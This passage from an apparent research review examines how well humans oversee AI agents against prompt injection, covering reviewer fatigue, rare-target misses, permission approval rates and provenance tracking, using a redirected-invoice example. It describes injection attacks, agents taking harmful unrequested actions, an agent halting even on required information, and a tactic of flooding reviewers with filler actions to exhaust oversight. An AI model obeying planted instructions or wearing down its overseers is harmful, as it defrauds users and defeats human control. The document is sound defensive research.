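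Participants' confidence was little help in identifying missed defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect survived, participants rated their confidence that the solution met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Similarly, in HAT-Lab, participants who began with high confidence in their ability to spot AI problems noticed 8.0% of the faults, and the rest noticed 8.9%. So a team can't identify weak reviews by asking reviewers how confident they are.

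Asking people how thoroughly they checked may work a little better. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants rated their thoroughness at 4.1 on average when they fixed the defect and 3.5 when they missed it. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a full point higher for the one they fixed. But the ratings were informative mainly when compared with a person's own usual answer, because people use such scales differently.

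Participants also spent longer on the tasks where they succeeded (10.8 minutes) than on those where they failed (5.8 minutes). Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect, so this doesn't show that slower checking finds more defects. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they succeeded (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish success from failure. An organisation that monitors its reviewers' clicks and keystrokes could easily misread frequent activity as a sign of careful checking.

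### Whether expertise helps

*Are You Sure?* claims that experts were more susceptible than other people, and calls this the "Expert's Paradox". It suggests that specialists judge the quality of the agent's work but trust the process behind it. That explanation is plausible, but the evidence that experts were more susceptible is weak. People with IT or coding expertise noticed something three to four percentage points less often than others under each of the three warnings. Across the three groups, the published percentages imply that experts noticed something in 44 of 357 cases (12.3%) and other participants in 84 of 552 (15.2%).

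A rough 95% interval for that difference runs from experts doing 7.4 points worse to 1.6 points better. This is too narrow because it treats three answers from the same person as independent. The paper puts most weight on the two coding tasks. In one, no experts noticed the fault, compared with 8.1% of others; in the other, 9.1% of experts and 13.5% of others did. These subgroups were small, as 8.1% and 13.5% would fit three and five people out of 37. The researchers also steered people with relevant backgrounds towards those tasks, so the comparison group may have included some who could code.

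The result on education is stronger. Participants with a master's degree or doctorate noticed 4.6% of the faults, compared with 10.7% for those with less education. But a doctorate in one field doesn't make someone an expert in another, so this is weak evidence on whether domain knowledge makes people notice fewer faults.

The silent-defect study suggests the opposite. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. With only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, these figures are also shaky, although the trend was statistically significant. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference. The two studies give no good reason to avoid expert reviewers. Knowing the subject probably helps reviewers catch errors in the subject itself, such as a mishandled refund, but it may not help them notice a problem with where the agent got its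 information.

### Watching the agent work

A live view should help with that last kind of fault, because the viewer sees the agent collect its information. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* tested live oversight with 22 people and 16 mock websites, each with one manipulative design, or dark pattern, such as a pre-ticked consent box or a false claim of scarcity. Every participant did eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's Operator on the other eight. The oversight was simulated. Participants watched recordings of Operator, paused them where Operator would have asked for confirmation, and either let it continue or skipped the rest.

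The researchers report that oversight improved avoidance on 14 of the 16 patterns, but their table shows improvement on ten, ties on four and worse results on two. Much of the improvement also came from Operator itself. In an earlier phase it had avoided eleven of the patterns without help, and it had stopped to ask the user on the other five. Those five had the lowest avoidance rates when people were overseeing:

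| Manipulative design | Avoided, working alone | Avoided, overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected settings | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded choice | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Important information made to look irrelevant | 20% | 33% |
| Average of the other eleven | 90% | 98% |

The other eleven patterns gave an overseer little to catch. The five where Operator paused for the user's input are a better test of the overseer. On those, the average rose from 33% to 54%, so people still let nearly half of the manipulations through, even though the pause may have made them look harder than they would have on their own. Each figure comes from roughly ten people, so any single row is weak evidence.

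Participants mostly accepted what the agent did until it surprised them, for example by not scrolling through the terms and conditions. Then they often ended the task, which could protect them from a manipulation they hadn't recognised. Every site contained a dark pattern, so the study can't show how often participants would have ended harmless tasks for the same reason.

People were also slightly less aware of the manipulation when overseeing the agent. They reported noticing nothing on 66% of tasks when overseeing and 59% when working alone, a difference of about 12 answers out of 176 in each condition. The researchers attribute this to attentional tunnelling, in which people focus on the agent's current path and stop looking at the rest of the page. Several participants looked only at the product Operator had chosen, and others inspected only the tab it had opened. One said of the alternatives,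 "I did not even see other ones."

The interface probably contributed. It showed the agent's written plan beside the live page, and eight participants said they switched between the two and missed steps. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which left less attention for judging whether the choice was good.

Tunnelling is harmless when the manipulation is on a product the agent has already passed over, but it matters when the evidence is somewhere the agent never goes. To an employee watching the invoice agent, each step follows sensibly from the one before. The agent never opens the supplier record with the old account number, and nothing on the screen gives the employee a reason to open it.

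Dark patterns are related to prompt injection, but the two differ in ways that limit what this experiment can show. Websites use dark patterns to manipulate human visitors, so people overseeing an agent can fall for the same trick as the agent. With an injection, the overseer may never see the trick and has to detect it from the agent's behaviour. That could be easier if the agent suddenly does something strange, or harder if it doesn't.

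### What people and agents each overlook

Oversight is most useful when the person catches what the agent misses. *The Obvious Invisible Threat* allows a rough comparison of people and agents, though none of the people in the study oversaw an agent. The researchers took 39 everyday web tasks, such as finding a flight booking, and made six malicious versions of each page, each with a different attack, for a total of 234. Six agents attempted every page. Each of 39 people did six tasks by hand, one with each attack, using a fictional person's details and with instructions to avoid privacy violations.

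| Attack on the page | Succeeded against people | Against Operator | Against five other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions in a privacy policy | 90% | 18% | 41–74% |
| A form field for irrelevant private data | 74% | 8% | 18–77% |
| A phishing link | 38% | 0% | 3–38% |
| A paid subscription switched on by default | 77% or 36% | 74% | 87–100% |
| Emotional pressure to subscribe | 69% or 67% | 0% | 0–3% |
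| A link that freezes the page | 10% | 0% | 0–18% |

The privacy policy is the closest of the six to an injection. It appeared in a pop-up before the end of the task, with commands buried in long legal text and a false justification for collecting the data. Of the 39 people, 38 accepted it, and 35 then entered private information that the task didn't require. People probably give the attacker the data because they skip text of this kind, while an agent probably does so because it reads all of it and may treat a sentence in the middle as an instruction.

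The scoring differed slightly between agents and people. An agent failed if it carried out the planted command, and a person failed if they agreed to the policy and then entered the data. The table therefore doesn't show exactly how much worse people did.

Emotional pressure to buy a subscription worked on about two thirds of people and almost never on agents, so a reviewer has little to add there. A person could help most with the subscription switched on by default, because the agents nearly always left it on. But the paper gives two figures for how often that attack succeeded on people, 35.9% (14 of 39) in its text and 76.9% (30 of 39) in its table. People are much better than agents at noticing unwanted defaults if the first figure is right, but about as bad as Operator if the second is.

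Operator's low rates also need careful interpretation, because it completed only 26% to 51% of tasks, depending on the attack. It often halted or asked the user when it encountered sensitive information, including information the task required. The agents date from early 2025 or before, so their failure rates are mostly of historical interest, but the findings about people should stay relevant for longer.

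The researchers conclude that human oversight offers limited protection. This goes further than their experiment supports, because filling in a form is a different job from checking one that someone else filled in. A reviewer with nothing else to do might read the policy, but one who follows the agent's path, as Operator's overseers did, might never look at it.

The fine-print study's result casts doubt on the common assumption that people easily detect visible attacks. In *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) tested agents against malicious instructions displayed openly in pop-ups, chat messages and emails. They say that people typically find such attacks easy to detect, but their scenarios assume that nobody is supervising. People may well notice a strange command in a chat window, but text in a privacy policy is just as visible, and almost nobody in the fine-print study acted on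 what it said.

### Checking that the task is finished

People in these studies mostly checked whether the work was done. One HAT-Lab participant trusted the AI with the logic and looked only for syntax errors. A participant in the silent-defect study assumed the code was correct once the tests passed. On the manipulative websites, 70% of people working alone noticed an extra item in their shopping cart and corrected the order, because the item didn't match what they had come to buy. Only 20% found the important information on a page that made it look irrelevant.

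People check AI output more carefully after they see it fail, at least for a while. Before their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users. Several said they began to check properly only after an output had gone wrong. One said that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it".

The experiment gives some support to that account. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failed tests, but one of 11 when one correct task came in between. However, the second figure comes from only six people, and the overall fix rate was about the same before any visible failure (39%) as after one (40%). If the effect is real, a single correct task was enough to undo it.

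Participants also fixed more silent defects after seeing how their first three solutions had turned out: 51% in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They ran extra checks about equally often in both rounds, but in the second they more often recognised the defect when they saw it. Practice could explain some of the gain. The feedback probably helped too, because it revealed failures that people would otherwise never have discovered. One participant had thought all three solutions were fine, learned that one had failed, and checked more thoroughly from then on.

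A successful injection usually provides no such feedback. An attacker who wants to stay hidden benefits from letting the agent finish the user's task. The invoice agent pays the 4,800 dollars, marks the invoice as paid and reports a total that matches the orders. An employee who reads the report to check that this week's payments went out will find that they did. The first visible sign of failure may come weeks later, when the packaging supplier sends a reminder that it hasn't been paid.

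## How repeated prompts and rare attacks lower detection

If four of the 2,000 supplier payments an employee reviews each month have been redirected, the employee sees one about once a week and should approve the rest. Research on people doing comparable work suggests four reasons the employee might miss a redirected payment. People pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it (habituation). Their attention slips during a long watch (loss of vigilance). They miss more targets when targets are rare. They also check a machine less closely once it has proved reliable (complacency).

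Any of these causes could have contributed to the fall in detection among Anthropic's testers, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The causes need different remedies. For example, changing how a prompt looks may slow habituation, but it does not address the rarity of attacks.

### Habituation to warnings

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, combined brain imaging and eye tracking with field experiments. In the field, people who received permission warnings over three weeks heeded substantially fewer of them as time went on. In another group, whose warnings kept changing in appearance, adherence fell much more slowly and was still high after three weeks. According to *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018), a summary from the researchers' university, people heeded the changing warnings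 20 percent more of the time, which could mean 20 percentage points or a relative increase of a fifth.

People can start paying less attention to a message after seeing it only a few times. The review *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* describes an experiment in which people spent about 15 seconds on a message at first and about 2 seconds after three exposures. Part of that drop is efficient, since people don't need 15 seconds to reread a message they already know. The shorter reading time becomes a problem when the message looks the same but the action behind it has changed.

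*Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* found that the brain responded less to repeated warnings, even though participants had probably seen similar ones in everyday computer use. The researchers note as a limitation that they repeated the warnings close together, whereas people usually see security warnings days or weeks apart. Agent prompts are more like the experiment in this respect, because a coding agent can prompt the user again within seconds. In laboratory work over five days, attention partly recovered between workdays but still fell sharply across the week.

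Harmless messages can also reduce attention to dangerous ones. In three experiments, two of them in the field, *The Fog of Warnings* found that habituation to ordinary notifications carried over to security warnings. This may happen even when people can consciously tell the two apart. Giving the warnings a different look, or a different way to respond, reduced the carry-over. The result suggests that a user who has approved a hundred requests to run a test suite could be less attentive when the agent requests a payment in the same dialog box.

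Of the four mechanisms, habituation has the evidence that most resembles agent review in form, because the field experiment also used permission requests. However, heeding a security warning is usually the safe choice, since the warning indicates that something may be wrong. An agent's permission prompt usually gives no such indication, and refusing it stops work that the user wanted done. The content of agent prompts also varies, which may slow habituation a little. But making the prompts more noticeable would not make the redirected payment look less ordinary.

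### Rare targets

In a visual search experiment, people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag, and say whether it is there. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that when Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task that appears to be the same experiment.

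Later studies found the effect in simple letter searches, in the detection of road hazards, and in medical images such as mammograms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that even trained radiologists and US airport security officers are susceptible, and calls the effect "particularly stubborn". According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets at a prevalence of 10% or below. It also reports miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and up to 95% for baggage screeners at work. Rarity can't be the only cause of a 95% miss rate, because the effect measured in laboratories is much smaller.

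Rare targets seem to lower detection mainly by making people more willing to answer "nothing there". *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets become rarer, people find fewer of them, raise fewer false alarms, and clear empty images faster. In signal detection theory, this is more a shift in the threshold, c, than a loss of sensitivity, d'. People also look at fewer objects in each image, so they never see some of the evidence. Sometimes the cause is partly physical, because a hand that has pressed the same key hundreds of times is ready to press it again.

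If sensitivity stayed the same in Wolfe's experiment, the rise in misses from 7% to 30% corresponds to a threshold shift of about 0.95 standard deviations. If the same shift occurred at a permission prompt, the detection rate of Yan's per-action group would fall from 59.6% to about 24%, and its false-alarm rate would fall from 5.9% to about 0.6%. This is only an illustration, because it treats the whole effect as a change in threshold and assumes that people judge written prompts as they judge X-ray images.

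A permission prompt resembles a baggage image in some ways. It stays on the screen until the reviewer chooses between two answers, one of which is nearly always right. Prevalence is also comparable: Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put it well below 1% for cancer screening and airport baggage checks, and the finance office's is 0.2%. But people in search experiments know what they are looking for and have nothing else to do, while a developer answering prompts has a project to finish and may not know what an attack looks like. Rarity may well reduce detection more in agent review than in the laboratory.

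Most remedies for missed rare targets have worked poorly. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including slower responses and a second searcher, and only one raised detection. In that one, they inserted bursts of trials in which targets were common and told people how they had done. This also raised false alarms, as one would expect if people had become more willing to report a target without getting better at seeing it.

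### Long watches

Vigilance research concerns people who watch for occasional signals over a long period. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that this work mostly used brief signals, which observers miss if they aren't paying attention at the time. A radiologist, by contrast, examines an image that stays visible until they move on.

By that distinction, vigilance matters most for someone who watches an agent work. The agent may type a new account number into the bank's form in a second, and an employee who looks away then will miss it. A permission prompt stays open until someone answers it, so a lapse of a few seconds does no harm. A tired reviewer can still answer it badly, but research on brief signals is less useful for predicting how badly.

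No published study appears to have measured how detection declines with time among people overseeing agents. The drop among Anthropic's testers may reflect elapsed time, the number of prompts they had answered, or both. Researchers could separate these effects by placing the dangerous prompt at random and varying the pace, so that some people answer 50 prompts in ten minutes and others in two hours. The results would help show whether shorter shifts would improve detection or whether only reducing the number of prompts would.

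### Trust in an agent that is usually right

Complacency and the effect of rarity are easy to confuse, because a reliable agent makes errors rare. Complacency comes from trusting the agent, while the effect of rarity comes from expecting few errors. A baggage screener who clears too many bags has learned that weapons are uncommon, but has no reason to trust whoever packed them, whereas a user who stops checking an agent has come to trust it.

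*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) quotes a participant who compared the agent to a new employee. The participant wanted to see intermediate steps at first, but would be content with the finished work after several tasks without errors, which is a sensible way to manage people. In a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 31.8% of software practitioners said they watch an agent less closely once it has performed reliably, and 57.0% were more willing to grant permission to a tool or vendor they trusted.

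These self-reports don't show how many errors people miss when they pay less attention. The silent-defect experiment comes closer to measuring that. Its results weakly suggest that a single correct task undoes the caution left by a visible failure. Complacency would produce this pattern, but the evidence comes from very few people.

An agent's past record is a poor guide to how it will respond to prompt injection. An agent may have handled 500 invoices correctly because nobody had tampered with them. That is weak evidence of what it will do with an invoice that an attacker has written to deceive it. Past reliability is good evidence about the agent's ordinary mistakes, but the user has no comparable record for attacks, because the successful ones mostly went unnoticed.

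### What approval rates can show

The largest body of field data comes from Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's August figure was 97%. Users were much less likely to approve plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presented.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through reflexively, but concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. When most requests are safe, careful and careless reviewers can have nearly the same approval rate. In the finance office, a perfect reviewer would stop the four thefts among 2,000 payments and approve 99.8%, while a reviewer who read nothing would approve 100% and miss all four. A reviewer with a 97% approval rate would reject 60 payments, which doesn't suggest someone who approves everything.

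The comparison with plans has a similar weakness. People reject a plan when they want the work done differently, and changing course is easy because the agent hasn't started. A command to run the tests gives them little to disagree with. The gap between 39% and 3% probably reflects some difference in attention, but it also reflects how often people have a reason to object. Newer models may also have proposed fewer commands worth refusing, so the rise from 93% to 97% doesn't show that users became more careless.

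Testing whether people read approval prompts requires knowing which actions they should have refused. Anthropic's planted commands meet that requirement, and they are much stronger evidence of inattention than the approval rate. Real use provides a little more evidence. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, about as severe as deleting rows from a production database. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, this figure doesn't show how common such harm is overall. Some of the actions may also have run under a standing rule without anyone seeing a prompt.

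As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% let the agent run an interpreter such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell command can. If both shares refer to all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. Many may not have realised this, since permission to run Python sounds much narrower than it is.

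Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses all permission prompts, and that 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 62% figure combines two quite different choices, since a user might reasonably turn off prompts for one harmless command without wanting to turn them all off.

Approval rates can't show the full effect of fatigue because they leave out actions that run without a prompt. The most tired reviewers may no longer see prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that the way users reviewed actions had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions. Some of these users said they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Fewer reports involved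 prompts that didn't tell the user what the command would do.

These reports can't show how often bypassing prompts causes damage, because people who bypass them without a problem have nothing to report. They do show that adding prompts may leave a team with less review than before, if the extra prompts lead people to turn prompts off.

### What practitioners say about their own reviewing

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and some apparently read certain requests and skim others.

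A third (33.6%) also said that they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but eventually "stopped caring" because the requests were so similar. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. These accounts fit habituation, but the interviewees also describe pressure to finish, which the laboratory studies leave out. One interviewee had three hours to deliver a piece of work and decided not to read any of the generated code. Changing the prompt's appearance would probably have made no difference to that person.

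People relax less when a request looks risky or unexpected. In the survey, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said they look harder at requests they didn't expect. This is a reasonable way to use limited attention, and it would probably catch an agent that suddenly tried to delete a home directory. It helps much less against an attacker who can make the harmful step look expected, as the redirected payment does.

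The survey respondents described their own behavior and may have done so too favorably. For instance, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, although fewer than half said they read the requests carefully. For the same reason, Salerno and colleagues suspect that more respondents have become less careful than admitted it. They also recruited through professional contacts and online communities, so their respondents may have had stronger views about permissions than most users.

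One of their recommendations, which follows directly from the interviews, concerns systems that learn from a user's past approvals which actions to allow in future. If the user gave those approvals because they were tired or running late, the system would treat lapses of attention as lasting preferences.

### A model of a reviewer who tires

If reviewers tire, a system that asks them to approve every action could be less safe than one that asks about fewer. *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a June 2026 paper by the independent researcher Emre Turan, explores this with 125 actions by a coding agent. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. A language model or a fixed rule then gave each action a risk score, and every action above a chosen threshold went to the reviewer.

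Turan first checked how far reviewers agree about what is risky. The reviewers were a language model in three roles, which he describes as cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance. He measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees. The three roles reached a kappa of 0.52. The pragmatic role called 87 of the actions safe and the cautious role only 45. Instructions about risk tolerance can therefore change a model's answers a good deal, but this comparison doesn't measure how often people would disagree, because no people took part. The labels come from one person, and the majority of the three roles matched them 74% of the time.

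Nor did anyone tire in this study. The reviewer is a formula for reliability after ℓ reviews:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C reviews, where C is the reviewer's capacity. Each further review lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the chance reaches 20% at the 65th review.

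Turan then varied the share of actions sent to the reviewer and counted how many dangerous ones got through, either because nobody saw them or because the reviewer was too tired:

| Capacity (reviews before fatigue) | Safest share to send for review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
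| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, the safest choice was to send reviewers less than everything. Turan notes that this result follows from the model's assumption that reviewers tire, not from observations of people.

The specific shares are even less transferable. Turan thought two thirds of the actions in the set (83 of 125) should go to a person, so a safest share of 64% to 72% is unsurprising. Aiming for 64% would make no sense in an office where one action in 500 is bad. The 20% floor also favours sending more actions to review, because even an exhausted reviewer in the model catches one dangerous action in five, while an action that skips review always gets through. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, but Anthropic's testers were far from perfect even early in their sessions.

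Turan's model may be most useful for studying deliberate flooding. An attacker who can put text in front of an agent may be able to make it propose many harmless actions before the harmful one. In the simulation, one policy sends 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25 prompts. Fifty filler actions then produce 44 prompts, 19 beyond capacity, and the attack succeeds about 40% of the time. A policy that sends 26% of routine actions does not tire the reviewer until the attacker has added about 100 fillers, after which the reviewer also begins to fail.

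In the finance office, an attacker might flood the reviewer with 50 trivial invoices the day before sending the altered one. Nobody seems to have tested this on real reviewers, but an attacker could try it with very little effort.

### Scheduling confirmations to save time

Zhou and colleagues examine the same trade-off from the user's side in a paper presented at the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction. They study when an agent should pause for confirmation during a long task. A user who has to confirm every step might as well do the work themselves, but if the agent pauses only at the end, one early error can spoil everything that follows.

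In a preliminary study, eight people supervised existing agents, and most followed the same routine. They looked at the result, went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited for the agent to redo the rest. The model calculates the expected time for this routine. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and the next check comes at step j. Slightly simplified, the expected time to finish the task is:

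T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × T\*(j) + Σₘ P(first error at m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + T\*(m − 1)]

T\*(j) is the shortest expected time from step j to the end. An algorithm works backwards from the last step and picks the checkpoints that minimise the total.

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people on shopping, image editing and a cooking game, using a simulated agent that got 87.5% to 93% of its steps right. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with the scheduled checks and 265 with a single check at the end, a reduction of 13.5%. Most of the time saved was on tasks with early errors, which took about 29% less time with the checks, while tasks with late errors took slightly longer. Scheduled checks were preferred by 81% of participants. Each confirmation took 38% less time, probably because there were fewer steps to think about.

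The model is hard to apply to security because it accounts only for time and assumes that a user who checks always gets the answer right. In the preliminary study, people failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials, even though nobody was trying to hide the errors. In the main experiment, six of each person's seven trials contained an error, so participants had good reason to look for one.

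The schedule also includes fewer checks as the agent becomes more accurate. In a ten-step task where confirming, diagnosing and redoing a step each take one unit of time, a check halfway through saves roughly three units at 90% accuracy per step, so it is worth the one unit it takes. At 99.9% accuracy, it saves only about 0.05 units. A scheduler that minimises time would therefore drop the check once errors are rare, even if one of the remaining errors is a 4,800-dollar payment to a thief. Zhou and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that future versions count money and risk as well as time, with compulsory checks for high-stakes actions.

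### How the number of prompts affects detection

A simple calculation shows how prompt volume and reviewer skill interact. Suppose agents propose 10,000 actions, 10 of which are hostile. An automated screen sends suspicious actions to a human reviewer and lets the rest run. A sensitive screen flags 90% of hostile actions and 5% of legitimate ones, while a selective screen flags 70% and 0.5%.

The example uses detection rates that Anthropic measured in its testers' sessions, 17% early in the sessions and 5% late. These rates are only illustrative, because nobody has measured detection behind either of these screens.

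| | Sensitive screen | Selective screen |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile actions flagged | 9 | 7 |
| Legitimate actions flagged | About 500 | About 50 |
| Total prompts | About 509 | About 57 |
| Hostile share of prompts | 1.8% | 12.3% |
| Assumed human detection rate | 5% | 17% |
| Hostile actions stopped | 0.45 | 1.2 |

The selective screen flags fewer attacks than the sensitive one, but the reviewer stops more than twice as many with it because there are only a ninth as many prompts to read. At 30 seconds each, reading the sensitive screen's prompts would take over four hours, while reading the selective screen's would take less than half an hour.

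The result depends entirely on the assumed difference in detection. If the reviewer stopped 17% of flagged hostile actions in both cases, more would be stopped with the sensitive screen (1.5) than with the selective one (1.2). The sensitive screen flags nine hostile actions for every seven that the selective screen flags, so the selective screen is better only if its reviewers' detection rate is at least 29% higher (nine sevenths of the other rate). If reviewers detect 17% with the selective screen, the two screens perform equally when reviewers detect about 13% with the sensitive one.

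How the prompts are spread out also matters. By Anthropic's figures, a person who answered all 57 in one session would be detecting less by the fiftieth. Ten people could share the sensitive screen's 509 prompts and answer about 51 each. If attention depends on the number of prompts per person, hiring more reviewers could help as much as a better screen. Hostile actions would still be rare, though, because each of the ten would see about one among 51 prompts.

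Some evidence suggests that fewer prompts do not necessarily improve detection. In Yan's experiment, the per-action group answered 18 prompts in about 142 seconds, or roughly 8 seconds each. The model-gated group spent 12 seconds on each of its 10 prompts but stopped slightly less of the overreach. The standing-rules group saw about 11 prompts on average and stopped even less. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, but a team that reduces its prompts should still measure whether detection improves.

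Real screens show a trade-off similar to that of the two invented ones in the example. The automated reviewer that Anthropic described in March has a fast first stage and a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the first one flags. The first stage alone flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. Adding the second stage reduced the share of ordinary actions flagged to 0.4% but raised the share of harmful actions missed to 17%. Of the same 10,000 actions, the first stage alone would flag about 859 and both stages together about 48, but the expected number of hostile actions flagged would fall only from 9.3 to 8.3.

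If a person reviewed those flagged actions, the shorter list would be the better choice if it helped them detect at least about 13% more. In practice, Claude Code blocks most flagged actions without asking anyone. Anthropic also measured the misses on only 52 real cases of overeager agent behavior, so the results may not apply to injections.

In the original example, human review misses more hostile actions than the selective screen does. The screen fails to flag three, and the person then approves nearly six of the seven it flagged.

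## Choosing which actions a person should review

If the invoice assistant asks the finance employee about all 2,000 payments in a month, 1,996 of them will be legitimate. A good trigger would select a much smaller set that still includes the four redirected payments. Seven signals could serve as triggers, and they differ considerably in what they catch and how much legitimate work they interrupt.

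### Consequence

The simplest method is to list the actions that are irreversible, costly, public or directed at someone outside the organisation. The developer marks the tools that perform them, and the software asks a person for approval before it calls a marked tool. GitHub Copilot Chat works roughly this way in Visual Studio Code. It reads files without approval but asks before doing anything else.

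Asking a person to confirm every consequential action covers harm from any cause, including attacks and the model's own mistakes, and nobody has to recognise an injection. However, it can require many confirmations. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, counted them on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and chat software. An agent running on GPT-5 that asked before every consequential call needed 52 confirmations for the tasks it completed, and it finished only 35% of all tasks without asking. These runs contained no attacks, so every confirmation was a false alarm from a security point of view.

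The number of approvals depends heavily on which actions the developer marks as consequential. In a second benchmark, WASP, agents had to post a comment or upvote a post on a copy of the coding site GitLab. Clicking and typing both counted as consequential, and the agents needed about three approvals per task.

A list of tools also misses dangerous actions by tools that seem harmless, such as one that updates a supplier's bank details. Even opening a web page can send private data to whoever runs the site, because the address can contain that data. The same tool can also be safe or dangerous depending on its arguments. For example, a file search might cover one project folder or the user's whole home directory.

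Limits on payment amounts partly solve this problem. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds, but only up to a limit set in the software, on the assumption that some customers will lie. A 1,000-dollar limit would exempt most small invoices from review and still require review of the 4,800-dollar payment. However, an attacker who learned the limit could avoid review by splitting that amount across five smaller invoices.

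### Provenance

Provenance tracking comes from information-flow control, an old software security technique that labels each piece of data and uses the labels to restrict where the data may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents in a system called FIDES. The simplest labels are trusted (T) and untrusted (U). Tracking would take three steps for the packaging invoice.

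1. Label each input. The employee's request is trusted. The order and the supplier record are trusted too, provided only finance staff can edit them. Everything in the emailed invoice is untrusted, including the amount and the new account number.
2. Carry the labels along. A value that the agent derives from several sources takes the least trusted label among them, which Kolluri and colleagues write as ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y), with T ⊔ U = U. Copying the account number into the bank's form or changing its format leaves it untrusted.
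3. Check the labels when they reach a consequential field. A payment involves a decision to pay, an account, an amount and a reference. Suppose the company's rule requires trusted labels on the decision and the account. The account number is untrusted, so the software holds the payment and asks the employee.

The second step is difficult because anything the language model has read could have influenced its next action. The cautious solution is to treat the whole context and every later action as untrusted once the agent has read one untrusted document. Since all the invoices arrive by email, the employee would again have to answer 2,000 prompts.

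FIDES avoids much of this by hiding untrusted data from the model that plans the actions. The planning model receives a placeholder in place of the invoice's account number and can pass it to the payment tool without reading the number. If the task requires reading the invoice, a separate model with no tools reads it and puts its answer behind another placeholder. The software can therefore treat the decision to pay as trusted and the account number as untrusted, and apply a different rule to each.

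The planning model sometimes needs information about the hidden text before it can continue. FIDES can restrict the separate model's answer to yes or no, which leaves very little room for planted instructions, but the answer can still be wrong. If the separate model incorrectly classifies the invoice's account as matching the supplier record, a payment to that account will go to the thief. The company can remove that risk by always paying the account on record.

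Which fields are checked matters as much as the tracking. In their tests, Costa and colleagues let the payment tool run whenever the decision to call it was trusted, regardless of the labels on its arguments. That rule blocks an extra transfer ordered by text in an invoice. It would let the redirected 4,800 dollars through, because the employee asked for the invoice to be paid and only the account number came from the attacker. FIDES can also check arguments, and it should do so for payments.

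A rule on the account field alone would also produce far fewer prompts than a rule on the whole context. Suppose 20 of the month's 2,000 invoices carry bank details that differ from the supplier record, 16 because suppliers changed banks and four because of attackers. If the assistant automatically pays invoices that match the record and sends the rest to the employee, the employee gets 20 prompts. Attackers are behind 20% of those prompts, compared with 0.2% of all invoices.

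The weak point is the record itself, because planted text may already have changed it. In the formal design of FIDES, a label survives being written to storage, so a planted account number would still be labeled untrusted when the agent read it back. The version that Costa and colleagues tested, however, attaches labels when a tool reads the data, and few supplier databases record where a bank account number came from. Without that information, a company has to treat the change of bank details as a consequential action itself and review it when it happens.

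### What provenance tracking costs

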